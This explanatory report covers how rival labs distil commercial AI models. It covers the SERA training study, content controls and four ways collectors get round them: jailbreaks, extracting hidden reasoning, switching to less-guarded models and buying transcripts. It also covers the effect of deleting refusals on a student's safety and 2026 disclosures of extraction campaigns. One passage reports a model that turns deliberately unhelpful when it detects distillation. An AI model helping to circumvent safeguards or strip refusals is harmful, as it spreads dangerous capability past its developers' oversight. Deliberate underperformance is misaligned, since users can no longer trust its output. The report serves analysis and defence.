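# Getting around AI content controls to collect training data from stronger models

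## Teacher outputs, content controls and the ways around them

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it routinely, usually to make a small, cheap model do most of what a large, expensive one can do. It becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to another company. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to the GPT and Claude models, forbid customers from using the outputs to train competing models. They also withhold some material. A model may refuse a request, a filter may block an answer before the customer sees it, and the reasoning behind an answer may be hidden. Some people who collect training data work around these limits.

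Techzine, a technology news site, traces distillation to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classifier could learn from the labels of a larger one and keep much of its knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the terms "teacher" and "student" in 2015. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into DistilBERT, which was 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster and kept 97 percent of BERT's performance. In Hinton's version, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet mostly see finished text, so distilling another company's model now usually means saving that text and training on it.

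### How rollouts become a student

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawful example. A small team led from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained a coding agent, which is a model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands until it has finished a task. The main teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The student was Qwen 3-32B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba.

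The training data is made from rollouts, each of which is one complete recorded output of a model on a task. A coding agent's rollout includes its reasoning, each command it sent to its tools, what the tools returned, and the finished patch, a list of lines to add and delete.

The team collected two rollouts for each task. In the first, the teacher received a codebase and a deliberately vague instruction to fix some kind of problem connected with a randomly chosen function. It looked around, made a change and submitted a patch, P₁. The teacher then wrote up that change as a pull request, the note with which programmers propose an edit to shared code. In the second rollout the teacher saw only the codebase and the note, and tried to make the same change again, which gave a second patch, P₂. The team scored the match as

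r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|,

the share of the first patch's changed lines that turn up again in the second. A score of 1 means that the teacher reproduced the whole change, and 0 that it reproduced none of it.

The teacher's own check then removed about 2 percent of the first rollouts. The team also removed duplicates and many of the rollouts that were too long for the student, which was trained on at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The team used the remaining rollouts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the training program goes through each rollout and adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable. After three passes over the data, the student works through a coding task much as the teacher did.

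Shen and colleagues measured the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a patch counts only if the project's tests pass. Qwen 3-32B solved 24.4 percent before this training. After 400 rollouts it solved 33.5 percent, and after 16,000 it solved 46.6 percent. The teacher solved 50.5 percent.

The data were cheap. These are the costs per rollout that the team worked out, with a pipeline called SWE-smith, which used a Claude model as teacher, for comparison:

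| Teacher, and where it ran | Generating the rollout | Training on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, through Z.ai's paid service | $0.036 | $0.056 | $0.092 |
| GLM-4.6 (a stronger sibling), same service | $0.114 | $0.056 | $0.170 |
| Open-weight teacher on rented hardware | $0.131 | $0.056 | $0.187 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through Anthropic's paid service | $0.467 | $0.056 | $0.523 |

At the lowest of these prices, the 16,000 rollouts and the training on them cost $1,469. Each rollout takes many requests because the agent goes back to the model after every command. The team estimates an average of 35 requests per rollout, so 16,000 rollouts would take about 560,000 requests. When a provider reports the size of a collection campaign in "exchanges", each exchange may therefore be only a small part of a rollout.

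In tests with up to 7,400 rollouts, students trained on failed rollouts (r = 0) did about as well as students trained on perfectly reproduced ones. With three training runs per setting and a p-value of .066, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference, and Shen and colleagues think verified code may start to matter once a student has learned the basics. They suggest that even a failed rollout demonstrates useful skills, such as navigating a codebase or turning an intention into an edit. If they are right, a collector who receives only final answers misses much of a rollout's value, which is in the intermediate steps.

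A teacher's output can be used for reinforcement learning (RL) as well as SFT. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes collectors who have the teacher write tens of thousands of tasks, then run RL on them. In RL the student makes its own attempts and the training program rewards the good ones, so the teacher doesn't have to demonstrate solutions.

### What the controls remove

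The team chose GLM-4.5-Air partly because it showed users its full reasoning. Closed commercial models show their customers less. A content control is anything that limits what a model shows a user, and three of them matter to someone collecting training data.

Trained refusals come from the model's own weights, because the developer has trained it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. A collector who sends one of these requests gets a short refusal instead of a rollout, so the dataset lacks examples for it. If the collector leaves the refusals in the dataset, SFT will push the student towards refusing as well.

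Filters are separate programs that read the request or the answer and stop the exchange if they recognise forbidden content, so the collector gets nothing or only a fragment. Most filters look for dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one that blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus spread more easily. Other filters look for the collecting itself. Anthropic runs classifiers built to recognise extraction attempts, and when it is confident of a match, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. Techzine reports that Claude Fable 5, one of the company's top models, responds more subtly. When it notices a distillation attempt, it hides how it reached its answer and is deliberately unhelpful. This is probably worse for a collector than a block, because the collector can mistake a spoiled rollout for a good one.

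How much refusals and filters limit a collector depends on the subject. According to Anthropic, distillation campaigns mostly target agentic work and tool use, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning. Models seldom refuse ordinary requests of that sort, so a filter for dangerous subjects removes little from such a dataset, but it removes a lot from one meant to teach a model to break into computers. Refusals and filters also hinder safety researchers, who need examples of harmful behaviour to study it. They often use helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions without training them to refuse.

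Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Techzine notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer disclose it in full. The customer may get a summary. Anthropic encrypts Claude's original reasoning and says that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. The collector's rollouts therefore lack the original reasoning on every subject, even when the request is harmless and the model answers it.

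Shen and colleagues tested how much a student model loses when the teacher's reasoning is missing. They trained one student on 4,200 complete rollouts and another on 4,200 rollouts with the reasoning deleted and the tool calls kept. The first solved 41 percent of the problems. The second solved 23 percent, roughly what Qwen 3-32B solved before any of this training. The gap is too large to be noise, although only the higher figure is an average over three runs. However, Qwen 3-32B can reason before it acts, and training on rollouts without reasoning may have taught it to stop reasoning, which would hurt it whatever else it learned. The experiment also compares full reasoning with none, while a customer of a commercial model often has a summary, or could write substitute reasoning with another model.

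A less controlled comparison in the same work supports the same conclusion. Training on about 4,900 rollouts from GLM-4.5-Air brought the student to 38.5 percent, while about 4,800 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought it to 30 percent, although the two teachers perform similarly on the benchmark. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to GLM's longer and more elaborate reasoning. The deletion experiment is better evidence because two models from different companies differ in many other ways.

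Access controls, unlike content controls, limit who may use a model and how much, through regional blocks, identity checks, rate limits and bans. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it can demand proof of identity from an account that shows signs of operating there or of reselling access. These controls do not change what a rollout contains, but they make rollouts scarcer and more expensive, which matters when a useful dataset takes hundreds of thousands of requests. Getting past them mostly means obtaining accounts, and Anthropic alleges that unauthorised laboratories do so through intermediaries that rely on false identities and stolen payment details.

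### How collectors get around them

Much of the public detail on circumvention comes from Anthropic, which is both a witness and an accuser with a commercial stake. The methods it describes are of four kinds:

- Manipulating requests: the collector words an input so that the model gives what its content controls should withhold. When the input works, it is a jailbreak.
- Misusing product features that handle protected reasoning: the collector ends up with readable text that the provider meant to keep hidden.
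- Moving to a less protected model: the collector puts the same requests to an older or weaker model from the same provider, or to another company's model with looser safeguards.
- Acquiring other people's transcripts: the collector buys records of exchanges between the teacher and its ordinary users, or saves them while acting as an intermediary.

Collectors can defeat a control on the model they are using by manipulating requests or misusing features. Anthropic says it rejected the great majority of one laboratory's attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, but that some succeeded. Even a low success rate is a concern, because a collector can repeat whatever worked.

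Switching to another model or acquiring transcripts leaves the content controls on the model with stronger safeguards intact. Anthropic gives an example from outside distillation, in which a researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the company's weakest class of models, because the filters on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic counts this as a success for the filters and judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help. By the same reasoning, a control succeeds when a collector has to settle for a weaker teacher. This reasoning fails if another company offers a model of about equal strength with fewer safeguards, because the collector then loses almost nothing by switching.

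A transcript contains only what its first owner saw. If the model refused, the transcript records the refusal, and if the provider showed a summary of the reasoning, the buyer gets the summary. The buyer avoids access controls, because the exchange took place on someone else's account, but no content control has been bypassed unless the seller used a jailbreak. Users may not know that their exchanges are being collected. Anthropic says that intermediaries often save users' exchanges without their consent and sell them, and that some developers secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

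An accusation that a laboratory "bypassed safeguards" may mean that a safeguard failed or that the laboratory got its training data elsewhere.

### Permission and the providers' terms

Lacking permission to collect a model's outputs is different from circumventing its content controls. A startup that pays for a model, asks it ordinary questions and trains a rival on the answers breaks the terms discussed below without getting around any content control. A safety researcher, by contrast, may try to jailbreak a model at its developer's invitation.

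Adversarial distillation is distillation from another company's model without permission. Anthropic uses the narrower term "illicit distillation", which it defines as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorisation. The startup in the example is neither covert nor industrial, so it would fall outside that definition. The American government makes a similar distinction. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* covers a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 in which the three agencies called distillation a legitimate technique but objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and efforts to bypass providers' controls.

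Authorised collection takes several forms. A developer may distil its own large models into smaller ones, and anyone may distil an open-weight model as far as its licence allows. A provider may also approve a particular use or sell a distillation service.

Without such approval, what a collector may do depends on the terms of service. OpenAI forbids consumers to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". It also forbids them to extract output automatically, evade rate limits or bypass safety measures, so a collector can breach the terms before training anything. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* repeat these bans. For companies, OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has a similar rule but allows for a "Permitted Exception", and OpenAI's *Business Terms* list two exceptions. Customers may use output to train models that sort or classify data, provided the models stay in-house, and to fine-tune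 models within OpenAI's own services.

Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, written for schools, prohibit customers from accessing the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", or from reselling the service, without express approval. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same wording from Anthropic's Commercial Terms. Customers also may not support a third party's attempt to do any of this, which would seem to cover an intermediary who sells transcripts to a laboratory. The laboratory itself may never have accepted the terms, and a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it.

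According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, which covers the version in force from 17 June 2025, the customer owns the outputs and Anthropic gives up its own interest in them. Even so, the customer promises to limit how it uses those outputs for training.

The meaning of "competing" is also unclear. Academic groups have openly published coding models trained on Claude's rollouts, and Shen and colleagues used Claude teachers in some of their comparison runs. A reader can't tell from the wording alone whether a research model of that size competes with Claude, and Anthropic can approve any use.

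In October 2024, according to Techzine, OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its leading models through its own paid service and gave them instructions. Techzine finds this hard to reconcile with the company's later warnings about distillation. The exception for fine-tuning within OpenAI's services makes the two easier to reconcile, because a customer could train a cheaper OpenAI model on a strong model's rollouts and OpenAI would earn money from both.

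## What the mathematics of imitation predicts

A collector who does not want the student to refuse can delete the teacher's refusals before training. This affects the student differently than obtaining the answers the teacher withheld, and a short derivation shows why.

### From the teacher's outputs to the student

Let x be a prompt and y a complete output, and write π(y|x) for the probability that the teacher produces y when it receives x. Every output is either a refusal or an answer, so the distribution splits in two:

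π(y|x) = r(x) · f(y|x) + (1 − r(x)) · a(y|x)

Here r(x) is the probability that the teacher refuses prompt x (unrelated to the patch score r in the previous section), f(y|x) is the distribution over wordings of a refusal, and a(y|x) is the distribution over the teacher's answers when it doesn't refuse.

SFT adjusts the student's own distribution, p(y|x). The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, starts from distillation on the teacher's probabilities for every next token. With text alone, the target shrinks to the one token the teacher happened to produce, and the loss for each record becomes −log p(y|x), which is small when the student gives the teacher's text a high probability. Averaged over many outputs to the same prompt, the loss is

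KL(π ‖ p) + H(π)

The entropy H(π) measures how varied the teacher's outputs are, and the student can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ p) measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. SFT therefore amounts to minimising this divergence, as *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) also notes. If the collector keeps every record, the best possible student matches the teacher exactly, so it refuses x with probability r(x).

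Now suppose the collector deletes the refusals. Only the second part of the mixture remains, and its probabilities have to add up to one again, so we divide by 1 − r(x):

(1 − r(x)) · a(y|x) / (1 − r(x)) = a(y|x)

*Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a filter that removes wrong answers. It points out that training only on correct solutions is equivalent to distilling from a teacher that is never wrong. Chen, Gao and Wu had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solve 1,000 logic puzzles and kept the 846 solutions that were correct and not too long. Such filters are common. *Fisher-R1* (2026) collected 4,611 statistical analyses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 3,851 that passed automatic checks, including one for the right conclusion.

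With refusals deleted, the loss becomes KL(a ‖ p) + H(a), and the best possible student has p = a. This target doesn't depend on the refusal probability r(x), so the student doesn't learn when the teacher declines. A teacher that refuses a certain prompt 5 percent of the time and one that refuses it 95 percent of the time set the same target if their answers are alike.

The refusal probability r(x) still affects the amount of data. If D(x) is how often the collector sends prompt x, the prompt's share of the filtered dataset is proportional to D(x) · (1 − r(x)). A prompt that the teacher always refuses leaves no records, so the student's response to it doesn't affect the loss. The student's behaviour on that prompt depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises from other prompts.

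### An invented example

These numbers are invented. A collector sends a teacher 100,000 prompts, of which 10,000 are in a risky domain such as computer intrusion. The teacher refuses 6,000 of the risky prompts and answers everything else. The collector could then train on any of three datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Refusals | Risky answers | Risky answers as a share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
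| Everything the teacher returned | 100,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4.0% |
| Refusals deleted | 94,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4.3% |
| Refusals deleted, 5,000 refused answers recovered | 99,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 9.1% |

In the last row, the collector got past the teacher's content controls on 5,000 of the refused prompts and deleted the remaining 1,000 refusals.

Neither filtered dataset contains any refusals, so the student cannot learn to refuse from either. The collector's filtering caused this, and it would have happened without a jailbreak. Circumvention caused a separate harm, added capability, by increasing the number of risky answers from 4,000 to 9,000.

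Lost refusals and added capability can each occur without the other. If a collector deletes refusals but doesn't circumvent any controls, the student learns no refusals and sees only the risky material the teacher produced without a jailbreak. If the collector instead recovers the 5,000 answers and keeps the other 1,000 refusals, the student trains on everything the jailbreaks yielded but may still refuse some requests. A provider that stopped every jailbreak would prevent the added capability but not the lost refusals, because it can't control what a collector deletes afterwards.

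Counting records, as the example does, measures capability only crudely. The 5,000 recovered answers may matter more than their number suggests, because the 4,000 prompts that the teacher answered without circumvention were probably milder. They may also matter less, because the student may already know much of the material from its original training, and because answers obtained by circumvention may be worse than the teacher's ordinary answers and so may not come from a(y|x). According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a student that learns only by copying can match its teacher but not surpass it.

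### A student that already refuses

The derivation describes the best possible student, trained for as long as necessary, while a real student starts with existing tendencies and trains for a few passes over the data.

Refusing may be one of those habits. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models that had only been pretrained (given their initial training on large amounts of text) refused 15 to 48 percent of harmful requests. Some developers encourage this. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines to help, and adding them to the pretraining data. A collector who starts from a finished chat model will usually have a student that refuses much more often.

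How quickly would SFT on filtered data remove such a habit? Take a student that refuses a prompt with probability s and otherwise answers exactly as the teacher does. Its avoidable loss on that prompt is

KL(a ‖ p) = −log(1 − s)

This loss is 0.92 when s is 0.6 and 0.01 when s is 0.01. Its slope with respect to the log-odds of refusing is s, so training reduces refusals strongly on prompts that the student often refuses and hardly at all on prompts that it rarely refuses.

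In the invented example, training on the 90,000 harmless records does almost nothing directly to weaken the student's refusals. Most of the weakening comes from the risky records. The 5,000 recovered answers are probably the largest source, because a student with ordinary safety training would refuse many of the same prompts as the teacher. The two causes are therefore separate only for a student that starts without refusals. If the student already refuses, circumvention can contribute to both harms.

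An experiment by König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, is consistent with this prediction. Their control students kept nearly all their refusals after training on about 1,000 harmless answers. This was an easy test, though, because each student was a copy of its teacher and the training required very little change.

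Short training can also fail to pass on the stronger model's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 690 filtered solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 23.8 to 18.4 percent, even though it had learned to check its work as DeepSeek-R1 does. A small dataset may therefore produce neither of the predicted effects.

### Behaviour that spreads beyond the data

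The formula treats each prompt separately, but training on one prompt changes the student's behaviour on others, sometimes in ways you wouldn't expect from the teacher or the data. In one experiment in *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), the teachers had learned to refuse when a certain phrase appeared at the end of a prompt. Their students still refused 95 to 97 percent of prompts with the phrase, but refusals after other added sentences rose from 45 to 56 percent. The students had learned a broader rule than the teachers'. If refusing can spread like this, answering presumably can too, so a student trained only on mild risky prompts might also answer severe ones.

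The split between refusals and answers is also less clear than the formula suggests. A teacher's answers may themselves be cautious, including a warning or leaving out a detail. This caution is part of a(y|x), so the filter doesn't remove it.

Deleting refusals removes the teacher's explicit policy, but less visible effects of its safety training can remain in its other answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same teacher, one more willing than the other to accept a risk to people in pursuit of a goal. Both answered ordinary science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version had got right. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students had different base models from their teachers, yet their choices moved towards their teacher's. In a test where an agent must choose between its objective and someone's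 safety, one student avoided the harmful option 59 percent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 percent after learning from the other. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers. On tests of plainly harmful requests, the choice of teacher made no consistent difference, as the derivation would predict.

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found it in three models when training was low-rank, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights, so it may depend on how a collector trains the student model.

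### Safety training afterwards

A developer can restore refusals by training the student further on them. In the formula, this brings back the first part of the mixture, with a new r(x) that the developer chooses, and leaves a(y|x) in place. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which short stock refusals were enough to make the student refuse again, although its reasoning could suffer considerably.

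Training meant to repair a student can also make it less safe. After distillation, Tang and Yen gave their students preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This made the students more careful, but those with the risk-accepting teacher were still less careful than those with the unmodified one. SFT on a safety dataset made all their students less careful and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Distilling a teacher's safe answers can likewise make students easier to jailbreak, according to *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026).

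Even a successful repair only restores the lost refusals. What the student learned from the 5,000 recovered answers could still resurface if someone jailbreaks it or, when the weights are public, trains the new refusals away.

### What experiments can check

One prediction is that SFT won't pass on a refusal policy that never appears in the collected text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* by training teachers to refuse whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The teachers refused 99.6 percent of such prompts. Their students, trained on text with no examples of the triggered refusal, refused 1.7 percent, compared with 2.2 percent before distillation. Knowledge did transfer. When the teachers had instead trained on the questions of a difficult science test, their text on other subjects raised the students' average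 score from 26 to 31 percent.

Students that learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text refused 20 percent of triggered prompts on average, and 85.5 percent in the most extreme case. The probabilities evidently contain traces of a refusal policy that the sampled text does not show. Adversarial distillation usually relies on text, so the relevant result is the near-total absence of refusals in students trained on text. However, those tests used a refusal tied to an arbitrary trigger, and a broader policy covering a whole domain might leave more traces in ordinary answers. The students also had all their weights trained, the condition under which subliminal learning failed to appear in the three models mentioned above. Most settings had a single training run, which matters more for the five-point gain in knowledge than for the near-total absence of refusals.

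To test whether filtering refusals out of a teacher's data causes a student model to lose its own, an experimenter can train some copies of the student on the full data and others on the same data with the refusals deleted, then compare both groups with the model as it was before this training. The earlier model is needed to tell whether training removed a habit of refusing or the student never had one.

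To test whether recovered answers add capability, an experimenter needs two datasets of equal size, one of which has recovered answers in place of some harmless records. If the sizes differed, the student trained on the recovered answers might do better simply because it saw more data. The experimenter also needs to measure capability separately from willingness, because a student that refuses a test question gets the same score as one that can't answer it.

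An outsider who has only the finished model can conclude much less. Both filtered datasets in the invented example contain no refusals, so a model that seldom refuses could have come from either one, or from a developer who never used a teacher and skipped safety training. A low refusal rate is therefore not evidence that anyone got around a content control. That evidence has to come from records of the data collection.

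## What providers and governments have observed

The companies that sell access to teacher models hold most of those records. A provider can see which account sent a request, roughly where it came from and what it asked for. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published some of what they found this way, and American security agencies added their own findings. Every laboratory they have named is Chinese. Moonshot AI, which they have accused repeatedly, denies that its leading model is a copy, and the Chinese government rejects the accusations.

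### The disclosures

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of jailbreaking OpenAI's service to obtain reasoning that the service hides by default, recalls Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In a memo to American lawmakers on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on other companies' models and that it had observed accounts linked to DeepSeek's employees, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that, according to OpenAI's disclosure to a House committee, these employees wrote code to access American models.

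Google reported a campaign against its Gemini models at about the same time. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* puts the campaign at more than 100,000 requests. Google called it theft of intellectual property and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of getting around its controls to collect training data from Claude. DeepSeek, whose campaign was the smallest, had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to teach its own models to steer away from these topics. MiniMax's campaign was still running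 when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In an April memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out guardrails. ASIS International reports that he also promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American companies. According to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026), he accused Moonshot on 22 July of copying Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, a model it had announced six days earlier.

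In a joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which trades outside China as Z.ai) have extracted data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies also say that the Chinese government probably knew.

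Two days later Anthropic described campaigns by seven laboratories, leaving out StepFun and adding Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the answers for training. Xiaomi saved conversations with its customers and sent them to Claude later. Anthropic found surveillance footage of one person in Moonshot's traffic and live passwords for a Russian government database in DeepSeek's. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect the customers' exchanges.

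OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort in July to extract protected reasoning, which the company hides from users. According to the Tribune, OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot but can't tell whether a single actor was behind all of it.

| Accuser, and date in 2026 | Accused | Accounts | Volume | Period | Content control targeted |
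|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February, in The Decoder | Companies and researchers | Not given | Over 100,000 requests | Not given | None named |
| Anthropic, 23 February | DeepSeek | About 24,000 for all three laboratories | Over 150,000 exchanges | Not given | Protected reasoning (a written substitute) |
| Same | Moonshot | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Not given | Protected reasoning, in a later phase |
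| Same | MiniMax | Not given separately | Over 13 million exchanges | Not given | None named |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September | Six companies | Not given | "Billions of tokens", "millions of exchanges/requests" | Since at least late 2024 | Protected reasoning, among other targets |
| Anthropic, 10 September | Alibaba | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 | Protected reasoning |
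| Same | Moonshot | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Over 23 million exchanges | May to July 2026 | Protected reasoning |
| Same | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July 2026 | Protected reasoning |
| Same | Zhipu | 273 in one ten-day period | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Protected reasoning; cyber safeguards |
| Same | Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 exchanges | 20 days in March and April 2026 | None named |
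| OpenAI, 30 September | A core cluster linked to Moonshot | Over 4,000 in two days; over 15,000 in a related cluster | 16,000 extraction attempts | 24 and 25 July 2026 | Protected reasoning |

Anthropic gives no volumes for SenseTime, or for MiniMax since February.

### What the figures count

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 4.3 million rollouts if each rollout took about 35 exchanges, as with the coding agent described earlier. The true number could be much higher, because a simple question and its answer make a complete rollout in one exchange.

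It could also be much lower, because collectors use a teacher for more than demonstrations. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and says most of them were for cleaning up data that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to develop training software, and Anthropic's figure for Alibaba doesn't separate demonstrations from other work.

OpenAI's figure of 16,000 covers requests that fitted an extraction pattern on two days. OpenAI says these attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say which models the operators had targeted or how many of the accounts had links to Moonshot. The success rate could be very low. The laboratory mentioned earlier made over 12,000 attempts on Claude's reasoning,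 most of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

OpenAI counted one kind of request over two days, while Anthropic counted all the traffic it attributed to Alibaba over about three months. The campaign OpenAI reported was therefore not necessarily ten thousand times smaller than the one Anthropic reported. Neither figure measures how many usable training examples were collected.

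The rise since February is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in its first disclosure. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million. DeepSeek may have collected far more, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising its traffic, and both are probably true to some extent.

The number of accounts is also a better measure of a reseller's size than of any one customer's activity, because collectors share resellers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic described a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

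### Protected reasoning as the usual target

Every row of the table that lists a content control lists the hiding of reasoning, and only Zhipu's row lists any other. Almost every collector had to get past access controls, and in several campaigns those were the only controls to get past. Xiaomi, for example, wanted ordinary coding work, which Claude does when asked.

Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all obtained readable reasoning from Claude, and that Alibaba turned it into SFT data for its Qwen models. OpenAI is more guarded about results. It says the operators manipulated interactions with its models so that protected reasoning could come out in readable form, and that they didn't break its encryption or get into a database.

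Tom's Hardware describes a 10 August paper in which outside researchers reported that they could recover hidden reasoning from models sold by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same attacks no longer worked after the three companies acknowledged the report. The findings make the providers' accounts technically plausible, but they don't show who exploited the weakness. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that the research also found signs pointing to Kimi models and to Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

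This fits the laboratories' goals, since they mostly wanted coding and agentic work, which models seldom refuse. In terms of the previous section's invented example, most of the reported circumvention improved answers to the 90,000 harmless prompts and obtained answers to few of the 6,000 refused ones.

The Tribune reports that OpenAI is concerned a company could train a model on extracted reasoning without keeping the safeguards that apply to the original model's answers. Anthropic says it found in its own experiments that distillation can help a student model with dangerous tasks even when the training data contain little about them.

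The pattern may partly reflect what providers look for. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts, so it will find those. If a collector jailbreaks a model for answers about hacking, Anthropic might mistake them for an ordinary cybercriminal and count the case as cyber misuse. Providers also have more reason to publicise the extraction of their models' reasoning, which is commercially valuable, than the failure of a safety filter.

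### Zhipu and the cyber exercises

Only one of the disclosed campaigns ran into safeguards on a dangerous subject. Anthropic says that before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu's researchers used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges. These are security exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system to find hidden text. The researchers then needed a strong model to solve the challenges.

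Zhipu employees first tried Fable, which has strengthened cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic, these safeguards "degraded" the collection, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. The employees moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name. Anthropic says they chose these models expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. The other laboratory's model then worked on the challenges, while Opus 4.6 mainly graded its responses.

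This is unusually direct evidence about a content control, because it concerns an actual collector pursuing its own goal. Fable's safeguards made Zhipu change its plans but didn't stop the project. Zhipu's loss depends on how much worse the substitute was at the challenges, and Anthropic doesn't compare the two models. The loss may have been small, since the substitute was another company's best model.

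Anthropic also doesn't explain what "degraded" means. Fable may have refused, a filter may have cut its answers short, or Fable may have been deliberately unhelpful, and each would have left Zhipu with a different dataset. Anthropic doesn't give a separate count of the cyber exchanges either. The 3.4 million in the table covers all the exchanges it attributes to Zhipu in those weeks.

The biggest gap is that Anthropic doesn't say whether Zhipu had to jailbreak the other laboratory's model. Capture-the-flag challenges are a standard part of security training, and a model with looser safeguards may have solved them without a jailbreak. In that case, Zhipu broke the provider's terms and probably got around its access controls, but didn't circumvent any content controls.

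The claim about the employees' motives is even harder to check. They were using Claude for part of the work, so Anthropic may have read their stated reasons, but it quotes none. The account makes Anthropic's newest model look better than a competitor's, though Anthropic concedes that its Opus 4.6 was one of the less protected models.

### From server logs to a trained model

Saying that a laboratory trained its model on stolen outputs involves four claims: someone sent the requests, the sender worked for the laboratory, the answers contained what the sender wanted, and the laboratory trained on them. A provider's logs are good evidence for the first claim and weaker evidence for each successive one.

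The traffic is easy to recognise at scale because few ordinary customers send requests in this pattern. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

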